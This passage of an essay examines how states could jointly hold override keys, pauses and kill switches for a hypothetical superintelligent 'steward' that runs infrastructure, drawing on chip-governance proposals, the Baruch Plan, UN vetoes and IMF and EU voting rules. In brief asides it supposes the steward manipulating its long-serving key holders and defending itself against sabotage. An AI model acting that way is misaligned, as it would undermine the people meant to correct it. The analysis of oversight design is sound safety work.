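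Aarne and Petrie also propose a *baseline ruleset*, a permanent minimum that chips fall back on when their rules expire. They compare it to a bill of rights. Small clusters of chips could always run anything, and certain approved programs could always run anywhere. States might then be more willing to accept being outvoted, because they could not lose everything. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely, and they expect a baseline to be very hard to build into early versions.

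A steward would need a baseline even more than ordinary chips would, because a lapse in its rules could cut off people's water. But the freedom for small clusters would be unsafe, since a few chips can run a model that took many thousands of chips to train. The list of approved programs is much more promising, because it could include simple software that kept the grids and pumps working while the steward was locked.

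Another idea, the *ratchet*, lets rules become looser but never stricter. Chip owners would not have to fear abusive new demands, and after a serious accident governments could ban all large computations and then allow them again one type at a time. But nobody could add a restriction when a new danger appeared. A steward under a ratchet would gain powers over the years and never lose any, so people would give up much of their ability to correct it.

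### A council of two

The other proposal is a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, monitor those above 10²², and gather all large clusters of AI chips at declared sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

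An Executive Council would govern the treaty. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could admit others later. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. Scher and colleagues want few members because an agreement can adapt faster when fewer parties have to approve a change. The council could invite other countries to its discussions, but they would have no vote.

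If waiting for the council would endanger security, the technical body's director can immediately change the limits on training, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The technical body can also pause a training run that shows worrying behavior. Starting a run in the monitored range requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

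This makes dangerous research easier to stop than to start, which is sensible. But the draft does not clearly exempt emergency orders from the members' general veto, so a country might be able to cancel a pause of its own project.

Other countries have even less say over the treaty itself. They can recommend amendments, but only the council can adopt them. The council must invite all parties to a conference every three years to review how the treaty is working, but the draft gives that conference no power to change anything. Any party can request a surprise inspection, but the council has to approve it by consensus, so the US and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The two countries would also run separate verification efforts with full access to the technical body's information, and the draft doesn't guarantee any other country the same access.

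Real diplomacy between the US and China is at a much earlier stage. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they would also create a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi later agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work. The incident channel and the shared principle are useful, but neither gives either country control over the other's AI systems.

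### If the steward were already in office

Both proposals govern how people develop AI and what they run on chips. Scher and colleagues' treaty would outlaw a steward until its members were satisfied that superintelligence was safe. Applying either scheme to a steward that was already governing would raise new problems.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that giving every approver a veto over AI research might be desirable, provided that the chips running critical services were exempt. A steward could not be exempt, because it is both a critical service and a possible danger, so deadlock over a steward would do more harm than deadlock over AI research.

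The key holders would also have to judge the steward's conduct instead of writing rules, because a chip can count computing operations but can't detect whether a steward is rationing water fairly. Even for ordinary AI, Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could recognize every harmful use, because the harm often comes from what people do with the results.

Cheating would also be more tempting. Aarne and Petrie model two rival powers that can either keep an agreement, which is worth 1 to each of them, or break it and race for dominance. The model counts losing the race as no better than catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5 and the race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, breaking the agreement first is worthwhile only for a power with more than a 74 percent chance of winning, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.74 is about 1.

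These numbers fit a race to superintelligence that hasn't happened yet. Once a steward was in office, a state that secretly corrected it once would gain a working superintelligence that already controlled other countries' infrastructure. If that were worth 3 instead of 1.5, cheating would be worthwhile at a 37 percent chance of success.

Chip locks could make matters worse, because a state that found a way around them could refuse to sign the repair while its rivals remained bound by the rules. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based only on inspections would probably be more stable, since a country that caught another cheating could respond immediately. With a steward, an immediate response would help only if the cheating state had not yet gained control.

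With a council of two, the United States and China could also collude to correct the steward so that it favored them both, and nobody else could block the change. Aarne and Petrie describe a chip design with the same weakness. Two blocs that distrust each other could each build a guarantee processor for every chip, and the chip would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. Countries outside the blocs could also trust the chip, but only as long as the blocs did not collude.

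A pause that required both countries' signatures would be hardest to get during a war between them, when each would suspect the other of wanting the steward stopped for military reasons. Scher and colleagues mention an alternative, not adopted in their draft, that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. For a steward, it would be safer to let either country order a pause of a few days and to require both signatures for anything longer.

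### States without a key can still sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project if it believes the project threatens its survival. They call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. Their theory implies that a state capable of sabotage would have an informal veto over building a steward, even if it were left out of a council.

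This veto is crude because it can stop a project but cannot correct it, and the saboteur does not have to hear objections first. It also works like a 1-of-*n* threshold, since any one state can use it alone. If each of five excluded states had an independent 5 percent chance in a given year of wrongly deciding that it had to act, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23 percent.

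MIRI's *Summary* of its research on AI governance also objects that countries would have to notice a threatening project before it became dangerous, and that sabotage could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will instead persuade states to accept inspections. They briefly mention joint off-switches as one way to make the standoff more stable.

Scher and colleagues would write part of this informal power into law. Under their draft, any party could take "protective actions", including military ones as a last resort, against an attempt to build superintelligence. The council would review each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself, which a smaller country could not do.

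Sabotage would be a weaker threat once the steward was in office. An attack on it would also be an attack on the hospitals and water supplies of 60 countries, and a superintelligence would probably defend itself better than any human security team could. Excluded states therefore have the most bargaining power before the steward takes over, and should demand a key then.

### How long governments can wait

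*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could become unable to restrain AI, even if they all wanted to restrain it. Barnett gives no deadline, because nobody knows how to recognize a point of no return in advance. He sorts the dangers by how easily governments could reverse them. A refusal to allow inspections is reversible. The spread of untracked chips and society's dependence on AI are hard to reverse. Progress in training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model are almost impossible to undo.

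Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take 10²² in about four years at the slow rate, or in little more than one year at the fast rate. Scher and colleagues would not require approval for training below 10²² operations, which 16 of the leading AI chips of 2023 could complete in about a week. They want to restrict research partly to slow the improvement in methods.

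The same trend undermines Aarne and Petrie's majority extension. Renewing the old rules would in effect loosen them, because after a year a fixed limit on computing would allow models that previously needed 3 to 60 times as much. An approver who opposed stricter rules would only have to keep refusing to sign them.

Creating a steward would itself be one of the nearly irreversible events on Barnett's list. Training spreads copies of a model across many machines, and the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, small enough for a pocket-sized drive. Since nobody could prove that every copy was gone, governments that dissolved a steward would have to monitor even small clusters of chips for surviving copies, perhaps indefinitely. Chip locks would help only if governments installed them, and tracked down the chips that lacked them, before anyone trained the steward.

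## Permanent vetoes: the Baruch Plan and the UN Security Council

The draft treaty on superintelligence would let the United States and China each veto its council's decisions. In 1946, by contrast, the United States proposed an international atomic energy authority whose punishments no country could veto. The Soviet Union would not accept this. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that people who study AI governance tend to draw cautionary lessons from the plan's failure.

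### Baruch's authority and Gromyko's ban

The proposal began as a report for the State Department by advisers under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the proposal's main idea, an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and do all the dangerous work itself. It would spread its plants across many countries so that no country would inherit them all if the authority collapsed.

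Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented a tougher version to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* reproduces, he demanded swift punishment for any country that built a bomb or seized one of the authority's plants. The UN Charter let each of the five great powers veto such a punishment, and Baruch wanted an exception: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He thought long debate was too dangerous, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months.

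Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Before that, the Soviet Union would have to let the authority survey its uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned Soviet secrets and then abandoned the plan halfway, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets' only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that under the plan they would have to give up both at once.

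A laboratory or government that built a steward could keep a hidden veto in the same way. It could promise to hand over the keys once the council had shown that its controls worked, and then never declare itself satisfied. Someone other than the builder should therefore decide when each stage of the handover is complete.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days after Baruch's speech with a proposed treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require countries to destroy all their stocks within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would still apply. This plan was just as lopsided as Baruch's. The United States would have disarmed almost immediately, while Stalin's secret bomb program, which he had made a priority in August 1945, could have continued until inspectors found it.

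### Ten votes to none

The two sides moved closer on inspections that autumn. According to a newspaper report of the Commission's session on 30 December (Kihss, 1946), Gromyko agreed that inspectors could decide by majority vote under their own rules, but still insisted that punishments needed the consent of all five great powers.

At the same session the Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report containing most of Baruch's plan. The report then went to the Security Council, which sent it back for more work. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution approving it. The General Assembly endorsed the plan by 40 votes to 6 that autumn, but its vote was not binding.

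If Gromyko's concession was sincere, great powers may accept majority rule for gathering evidence about a steward even if they demand a veto over dissolving it. Majority rule on evidence alone would still be useful, but his sincerity is doubtful. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses Stalin's cables to show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely, but warns that they may not have thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

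### Who was to blame

Many historians think Stalin would never have accepted international control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. The historian Shane Maddock puts more blame on the Americans and argues that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. A third explanation is that no inspection system could have satisfied both sides, because inspectors who saw enough to reassure Washington would also have seen enough to help it bomb Soviet factories.

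These explanations are compatible, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail. They doubt that better negotiating would have saved it. Success would have required something as drastic as a different Soviet leader or much less rivalry in Europe.

American overconfidence made matters worse. In 1944, two of the government's senior science advisers estimated that the American lead would last three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviets would need about 20 years. They tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. A government that expected to lead in AI for decades would likewise see little reason to share control of it.

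The veto probably mattered less than Baruch believed. Wallace, the diplomat Dean Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that it was irrelevant, because the only serious punishment for secretly building bombs was war, and other countries could go to war without the Council's permission. Their argument is convincing for bombs but not for a steward. If the steward's switches accept only a valid order from the council, one holder's veto blocks that order, and the others could resort only to sabotage.

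### How five vetoes became permanent

The Charter, signed in San Francisco in June 1945, gave permanent seats on the Security Council to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Under the current Article 27, as *Amendments to the Charter of the United Nations* (2009) explains, nine of the fifteen members can decide a procedural question, but any other decision needs nine votes, including those of all five permanent members. In practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision.

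The vetoes matter much more than the number of votes. Suppose that the Council held the override to a steward, that each member was independently right eight times in ten, and that nobody abstained:

| Rule | Needed override fails | Wrongful override succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Any 9 of 15 | 1.8% | 0.08% |
| 9 of 15, including all five permanent members | 67% | 0.004% |

Wrongful overrides are already rare without the vetoes, and the vetoes make them about 20 times rarer. But with the vetoes, the Council fails to act in two out of three cases where it should.

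Many smaller countries opposed the veto in San Francisco. Tom Connally, a senator in the US delegation, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have torn up the Charter. He then ripped up a copy in front of them. According to the Fiker Institute's *Reforming the UN Charter* (2026), Augusto Lopez-Claros, an advocate of a new charter, says 17 states accepted the existing one only after Article 109 promised them a review conference within ten years.

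The United Nations' *Chapter XVIII* shows that the Charter guaranteed only that, if no conference had met by the General Assembly's tenth annual session, the proposal to call one would go on the agenda. Holding it would then take the votes of a majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Security Council. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold a conference "at an appropriate time", but it has never met.

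Even a conference could not remove a veto by itself. Under both Article 108, which covers ordinary amendments, and Article 109, a change takes effect only when two-thirds of the 193 members (129) have ratified it, including all five permanent members. Blocking an amendment would take 65 ordinary members, but any permanent member can do it alone and so keep its veto indefinitely.

### What has changed since 1945

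The Charter can still be amended. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*, an amendment that took effect on 31 August 1965 enlarged the Council from 11 members to 15 and raised the number of votes needed from seven to nine. In the Assembly's 1963 vote, France and the Soviet Union opposed the change and the United States and Britain abstained, but all four ratified it within two years. The newly independent countries of Africa and Asia had become too numerous to ignore, and the amendment gave them seats without removing any member's veto.

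One permanent seat did change hands without an amendment. In 1971 the General Assembly voted to recognize the government in Beijing, instead of the one in Taiwan, as China's representative, and the veto went with the seat. A steward's key could change hands the same way if a country had a coup or two governments claimed to represent it. The founding rules should therefore specify who decides such disputes.

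### Uniting for Peace

The Assembly also found a partial way around the veto. In June 1950 the Council could authorize the defense of South Korea only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. When the Soviet delegate returned and began blocking further action, the United States promoted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution, which the Assembly adopted that November. Under the resolution, if a veto prevents the Council from dealing with a threat to peace, the Assembly can meet within 24 hours and recommend collective measures, including armed force. Either a majority of UN members or any nine members of the Council (seven at the time) can call the session. The Council's vote to do so is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it.

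This has sometimes worked. After Britain and France used their vetoes during the Suez crisis of 1956, the Assembly called for a ceasefire and created the first UN peacekeeping force. Both countries withdrew, largely because the United States put financial pressure on them. In March 2022 the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia did not.

The Assembly's resolutions can legitimize what countries can already do, but they cannot compel a country that refuses. A steward's assembly would have the same weakness if it could only recommend a pause while the council held every key. The rules could instead give the assembly its own key, which would become valid if a veto blocked the council for, say, 48 hours and two-thirds of countries then voted for a pause. The steward could keep acting during those two days and the vote, so this would help against a slow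 failure but not a fast one.

### Seventeen rounds without a text

Negotiations to reform the Council have gone on since 2009 without producing even a draft to negotiate over. In July 2026 the Assembly carried them over to its next session, a step that IANS's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026) calls an annual ritual. Xinhua's *China welcomes rollover of intergovernmental negotiations on Security Council reform* (2026) reports that China welcomed the decision and asked everyone to keep to the principle of consensus.

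India objects that consensus has become a veto in disguise. Its ambassador complained in October that 17 rounds of talks had produced nothing, according to IANS's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026). A small group led by Italy, which includes Pakistan, has used procedure to stop the talks from adopting a text. None of its members has a permanent veto, so an unwritten rule of consensus can entrench an arrangement even without a Charter provision. Russia supports adding seats for Africa and Asia but not for the West, according to Sevryuk and Kostina (2026) in the Izvestia article *Massa veto*.

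India also wants any new permanent member to have a veto. That would be fairer to India, but it would make the Council even less able to act. If six countries joined on those terms and each of the eleven veto holders was right eight times in ten, they would all support a needed decision less than 9 percent of the time.

Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it. It did so on 1 October 2026, after China and Russia blocked a panel of experts on sanctions against Iran. The debate makes countries explain themselves, but Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) notes that the debate does not override the veto.

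Other reformers want to hold the Charter review conference that never met. Former heads of state and government called for it in June, according to the Article 109 Coalition's *Former world leaders call for invoking Article 109 in Madrid* (2026). The campaign's timetable, given in the Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter*, is for the General Assembly to approve the conference in 2027 and for delegates to meet in 2030. Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* correctly stresses that the permanent members cannot veto the conference, but any one of them can refuse to ratify what it proposes. The conference could still embarrass the permanent members into concessions, as the majority did in the 1960s.

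### Why the first list of key holders might last

A treaty that created a steward's override would probably give keys to whichever countries were strongest in AI at the time. Those countries could refuse to join without a veto over any change to who holds the keys. By the time others caught up, it would be too late to renegotiate. About two-thirds of today's UN members were still colonies when the Charter was written, according to Devex's *Heba Aly on the fight to give two-thirds of the world*, so they had no part in granting the vetoes they live under.

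Permanent key holders would also be easier for the steward to manipulate, because it would have decades to study the same five governments.

But there is a good argument for making the list hard to change. Suppose correcting the steward takes nine of twelve key holders, but seven can vote to replace the other five. Seven plotters could then install five allies and correct the steward with all twelve keys. So the threshold for every decision is, in effect, no higher than the threshold for changing the list. A country with reason to fear its rivals would be sensible to insist on protection against this.

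The country needs protection against sudden change, and a permanent veto goes much further than that. Sweden's parliament normally amends the constitution by passing the same text twice, with a general election in between. If replacing a steward's key holder took two votes five years apart, with a two-thirds majority each time, plotters would have to keep control of the assembly, in public view, for five years.

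### Four ways to loosen the founders' grip

The record of Article 109 suggests that a scheduled review achieves little if the existing arrangement continues when the reviewers fail to agree, because the current key holders can wait. A review would have more force if their keys lapsed on a fixed date.

The founders might accept this more readily than expected. Suppose a government values each year of holding a key 5 percent less than the year before. A key that lasts 30 years is then worth 79 percent as much to that government as a permanent one. The founders would give up the other 21 percent, and countries that hope to catch up would gain a great deal.

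An arrangement with an expiry date can still become permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes the Security Council's five permanent members as nuclear-weapon states. After its first 25 years, its members had to decide how long to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. They had no agreed replacement and did not want to lose the limits on everyone else. If a steward's keys expired with no new holders ready, nobody could stop the steward, so frightened governments would probably renew the old keys. The steward's treaty should set a default in advance, such as having the assembly elect new holders by a fixed procedure, and the old keys should work until the new ones do.

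Another remedy is to let the other holders remove one from the list without its vote. Baruch's proposal rested on a similar principle, that no country should be able to shield itself from punishment. But a majority could then expel its opponents one at a time. With five holders, four could remove the fifth, three could then remove the fourth, and so on until two were left. Limiting removals to one every ten years, and giving the vacant key to a country the majority did not choose, would make this much less attractive.

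A formula can redistribute power without a vote. After the 1920 census, the US Congress failed for years to redistribute seats in the House of Representatives, partly because members from states that would lose seats resisted. A 1929 law made the redistribution automatic after each census. The International Monetary Fund, by contrast, has to negotiate changes to its members' voting shares. A steward's keys could move every ten years according to population, or according to how many people depended on the steward for essential services. Population is safer because, if keys followed dependence, a steward that decided where to expand its services could influence who held the keys, and governments would have a reason to dismiss their human operators.

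A combination would be better than any of these alone. The founding countries could have secure keys for 30 years. After that, most of the holders would be chosen by a population formula, and the assembly would elect the rest. Any earlier change would require the two slow votes. Some powerful country might still refuse these terms, and the others would have to decide whether an agreement without it was worth having.

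They would get better terms before anyone knows who will build a steward, but international talks are only beginning. On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported from a summit in Barbados. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) lists his suggested starting points as safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he also said countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, a position close to the all-affected principle.

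None of this would give anyone the power to stop an AI system. But whichever countries run the testing regime would have the inspectors and the evidence, so they would be the obvious candidates to hold that power first. Countries that want those roles to rotate should write rotation into the framework now, while no government can veto it.

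## Weighted votes: the IMF, the EU Council and Intelsat

A council without permanent vetoes still needs a rule for counting votes. If every country has one vote, Iceland's 400,000 people count for as much as India's 1.46 billion. Many international bodies therefore give some members more votes than others, according to population, wealth or use of a service. But a country's number of votes can be a poor guide to its influence on the result.

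### When 49 votes count for no more than one

Suppose countries A, B and C hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a decision needs 51. In 1965 the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed measuring power by listing every group that can win and counting how often each member is *critical*, meaning that the group would lose without that member.

| Winning group | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
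| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A is critical three times, and B and C once each. Dividing each count by the total of five gives the *Banzhaf index*, each member's share of the power, which is 60 percent for A and 20 percent each for B and C. B has no more power with 49 votes than C has with one, because B and C together are one vote short and each needs A to win.

In the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, Luxembourg's vote could not change the result on a proposal from the European Commission. From 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A Commission proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could make the difference only if the countries in favor had exactly 11 votes without it, which was impossible because every other country had an even number.

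The index treats every possible group as equally likely, so it does not account for alliances. It is still a good test of a voting rule before anyone knows who will side with whom.

### Penrose's square root

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, had worked on a similar problem in 1946. He wanted to know how much power each country should have in a world assembly if everyone was to have equal influence. A person affects the outcome only by tipping their own country's vote, and the larger the country, the less likely that is.

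Penrose assumed that people vote independently, as if each tossed a coin. In a country of *N* voters, the chance that everyone else splits evenly, so that one person's vote decides the result, is then about √(2/(π*N*)). That is one in 790 for a country of 0.4 million voters and one in 47,000 for a country of 1.4 billion. The larger country has 3,500 times as many people, but each of them is only about 59 times less likely to decide its vote. To give citizens of both countries equal influence, the larger country's delegate therefore needs about 59 times as much power as the smaller country's. In general, a delegate's power should be proportional to the square root of the country's population.

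The coin-tossing assumption is the weak point because it implies that a vote among 1.4 billion people would typically be decided by about 37,000 votes, or 0.003 percent. Real voters follow the same news and the same parties, so real margins are far wider. If the typical margin is a few percent in countries of every size, a voter's chance of deciding the result falls in proportion to population, so a country's power should be proportional to its population. In 2004, Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi found roughly this pattern in American and European elections.

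Votes about a steward would be even less independent, because a blackout would push voters across a whole country the same way. Many governments also do not let their citizens decide how the country votes. The square root may still be a reasonable compromise between equal states and equal people, but Penrose's argument for it is not convincing here.

### How 85 percent became an American veto

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble. Each member pays in a *quota* and receives one vote for every 100,000 units of it, measured in the fund's own accounting currency. Each member also receives the same number of *basic votes*. According to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026), Ethiopia has 4,459 votes, or 0.09 percent of the total. About a third of those are basic votes. The United States has about 831,000 votes, or 16.5 percent.

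Basic votes made up about 11 percent of all votes when the fund began. Each member's number stayed fixed while quotas grew, so by the 2000s the share of basic votes had fallen to about 2 percent. A later reform fixed it at 5.5 percent. A steward's treaty should likewise protect small countries with a fixed share of the votes, since a fixed number loses weight as other votes grow.

The IMF's most important decisions, such as amending its founding agreement or expelling a member, need 85 percent of the votes. Any country with more than 15 percent therefore has a veto, and only the United States has that many. By contrast, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together hold 14.8 percent of the quotas.

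In 2010 the IMF's members agreed on a reform that would double total quotas and give more votes to large emerging economies. Part of it required a *double majority*, in which a proposal must meet two thresholds. Three-fifths of the members had to accept it, and those members had to hold 85 percent of the votes. By April 2015 most countries had agreed, but the Congressional Research Service (2015) noted that American approval was essential and that US law required Congress to authorize it. Congress gave its authorization that December, and the reform took effect in January 2016.

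The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* lists 149 members that had accepted by then, with 94.04 percent of the votes. The other 148 held 77.3 percent, so the reform would have failed without the United States. The United States kept its veto under the new shares. *Voting Share Reform at the IMF* calculates that developing countries outside Brazil, Russia, India and China lost about three percentage points.

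An IMF quota increase is again waiting for US consent. In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50 percent increase, which needs the consent of members holding 85 percent of quotas. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States had not, and the increase cannot take effect without it because the other members together hold only about 82.6 percent. A year later the US Treasury was still seeking Congress's approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

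The IMF could wait because it had other money to lend, but a steward that needed correcting could do harm throughout a five-year delay, even if nearly every government had agreed on the correction.

### Four states to block in the EU Council

The Council of the European Union, in which national ministers vote on laws, decides most proposals by a double majority that gives no member a veto. A proposal passes if 55 percent of the member states, now 15 of 27, vote in favor and those states contain at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

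States with more than 35 percent of the population can therefore block a proposal, but only if there are at least four of them. Germany, France and Italy have about 47 percent between them but still need a fourth state to block one. If Malta joins them, its vote matters as much as Germany's, even though it has only about 0.1 percent of the EU's people. This resembles the earlier example, in which C's single vote mattered as much as B's 49.

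The four-state rule would suit a steward's override, because it prevents two or three very populous countries from protecting a steward that favors them. India and China have about 35 percent of the world's people, so without such a rule they could together block any decision that needed the support of countries with two-thirds of the world's population.

In 2007, Poland wanted to base each country's votes in the Council on the square root of its population, a rule proposed by Penrose, but the other governments refused. Germany would have lost a lot of weight relative to smaller countries, and few voters would have understood why.

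### Intelsat and votes by use

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites, gave its members votes according to their use of it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that negotiators estimated future use from international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1 percent. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometers, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico increased the American share. Anyone who proposes giving votes to the countries with the most at stake in a steward would face similar arguments about what to count.

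New members diluted the American share of the vote, but it could never fall below 50.5 percent. The United States could therefore block anything and decide routine matters alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5 percent of the vote. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 percent, so at least some European countries had to agree. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them forever.

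In 1973 a permanent agreement replaced this arrangement and capped the American share at 40 percent. The United States accepted the cap because the 1964 agreement had promised new negotiations, and because control had mattered most to it in the early years, when Intelsat was choosing its technology. Under the new rules, which resembled the EU's, a decision passed with two-thirds of the votes on the board, or with the support of all but three governors, regardless of how many votes they held. A member with 40 percent of the votes therefore could not block a decision alone.

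### Buying a share of the project

Forethought, a research group, thinks Intelsat is a promising model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work as well as skilled people. Intelsat took two years to negotiate, and its satellites covered the globe five years later. Its voting rules kept the United States in charge while giving its allies real influence. Forethought concedes that AGI would have far more military importance than satellites did, so governments might be less willing to share it. But the United States depends on its allies more than it did then, especially for chips made in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands.

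Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a draft treaty. The United States would have 52 percent of the shares, and eight other founding countries would have 15 percent between them. The project would reserve 10 percent for countries that followed its rules and sell the remaining 23 percent. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

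The founders' condition appears in the proposal but not in the draft treaty. Without it, the United States could end up able to set the AI's goals alone. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent, and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent.

The proposal treats stopping the AI differently, giving leaders of all nine founding countries access to kill switches in the data centers in case the United States tried to take over the project. If any one leader could use the switches alone, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of being captured by a hostile outsider, there would be a 37 percent chance that at least one was captured. That risk may be tolerable for an AI still in development, but it would be reckless to accept it for a steward that ran power grids.

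Forethought admits that the choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. Ethiopia would receive about 0.1 percent of the shares, close to its voting share at the IMF, and no seat on the board, which is open only to countries that provide more than 1 percent of the investment.

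In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes relying on companies instead. People, pension funds and governments around the world would buy shares in the firms that build AGI, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. The host government would regulate the firms but promise not to seize them. Bostrom argues that this is fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people. He calculates that control of such a project would be distributed even more unequally than the world's stocks.

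He acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but replies that they would have even less under most realistic alternatives. This is a reasonable defense of his plan when the alternative is a national monopoly, but a much weaker one when the alternative is an override held by many states, under which Ethiopia would not have to buy its votes.

Shares also need not carry equal votes. In Bostrom's example, three classes of share carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If founders held a million of the 1,000-vote shares and the public held 500 million of the one-vote shares, the founders would have two-thirds of the votes with 0.2 percent of the shares. The single share that Anthropic's founders hold jointly works on a similar principle. A critic in the online discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* objects that the plan rewards founders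 and early investors for having taken risks with everyone's future. Bostrom answers that governments could tax their gains heavily. Such taxes would not reduce their voting power.

Bostrom intends his model for the period before full superintelligence, so it is not a plan for governing a steward. But the shareholders of the company that built the steward might expect to keep their votes after the steward took office.

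### Six countries vote on dissolution

The table compares the formulas in a hypothetical vote by six countries on dissolving a steward, where dissolution needs two-thirds of the votes. It uses IMF quotas to measure economic weight. In the middle columns, the first number is a country's percentage of the votes and the second is its percentage of the power on the Banzhaf index. The last column shows a double majority of four countries with two-thirds of the six countries' combined population.

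| Country | One vote each | Population | Square root | IMF quota | Double majority (power) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17 → 17 | 43 → 50 | 33 → 34 | 9 → 0 | 32 |
| China | 17 → 17 | 41 → 50 | 32 → 30 | 20 → 20 | 32 |
| United States | 17 → 17 | 10 → 0 | 16 → 11 | 54 → 60 | 9 |
| Ethiopia | 17 → 17 | 4 → 0 | 10 → 11 | 0.2 → 0 | 9 |
| Germany | 17 → 17 | 2 → 0 | 8 → 11 | 17 → 20 | 9 |
| Iceland | 17 → 17 | 0.01 → 0 | 0.5 → 2 | 0.2 → 0 | 9 |

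Under the population rule, India and China can dissolve the steward together, but neither can do so without the other, so no other country's vote matters. Ethiopia, with 135 million people, has no more power than Iceland. Under IMF quotas, the United States needs the support of either China or Germany, and India's support never makes a difference. Iceland's quota is slightly larger than Ethiopia's, although Ethiopia has more than 300 times as many people.

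Square-root weighting gives Iceland a little power and gives the United States, Ethiopia and Germany equal power, even though the United States has twice Germany's votes. Penrose's rule concerns power, so a designer would have to adjust the votes or the threshold until each country's power matched the rule.

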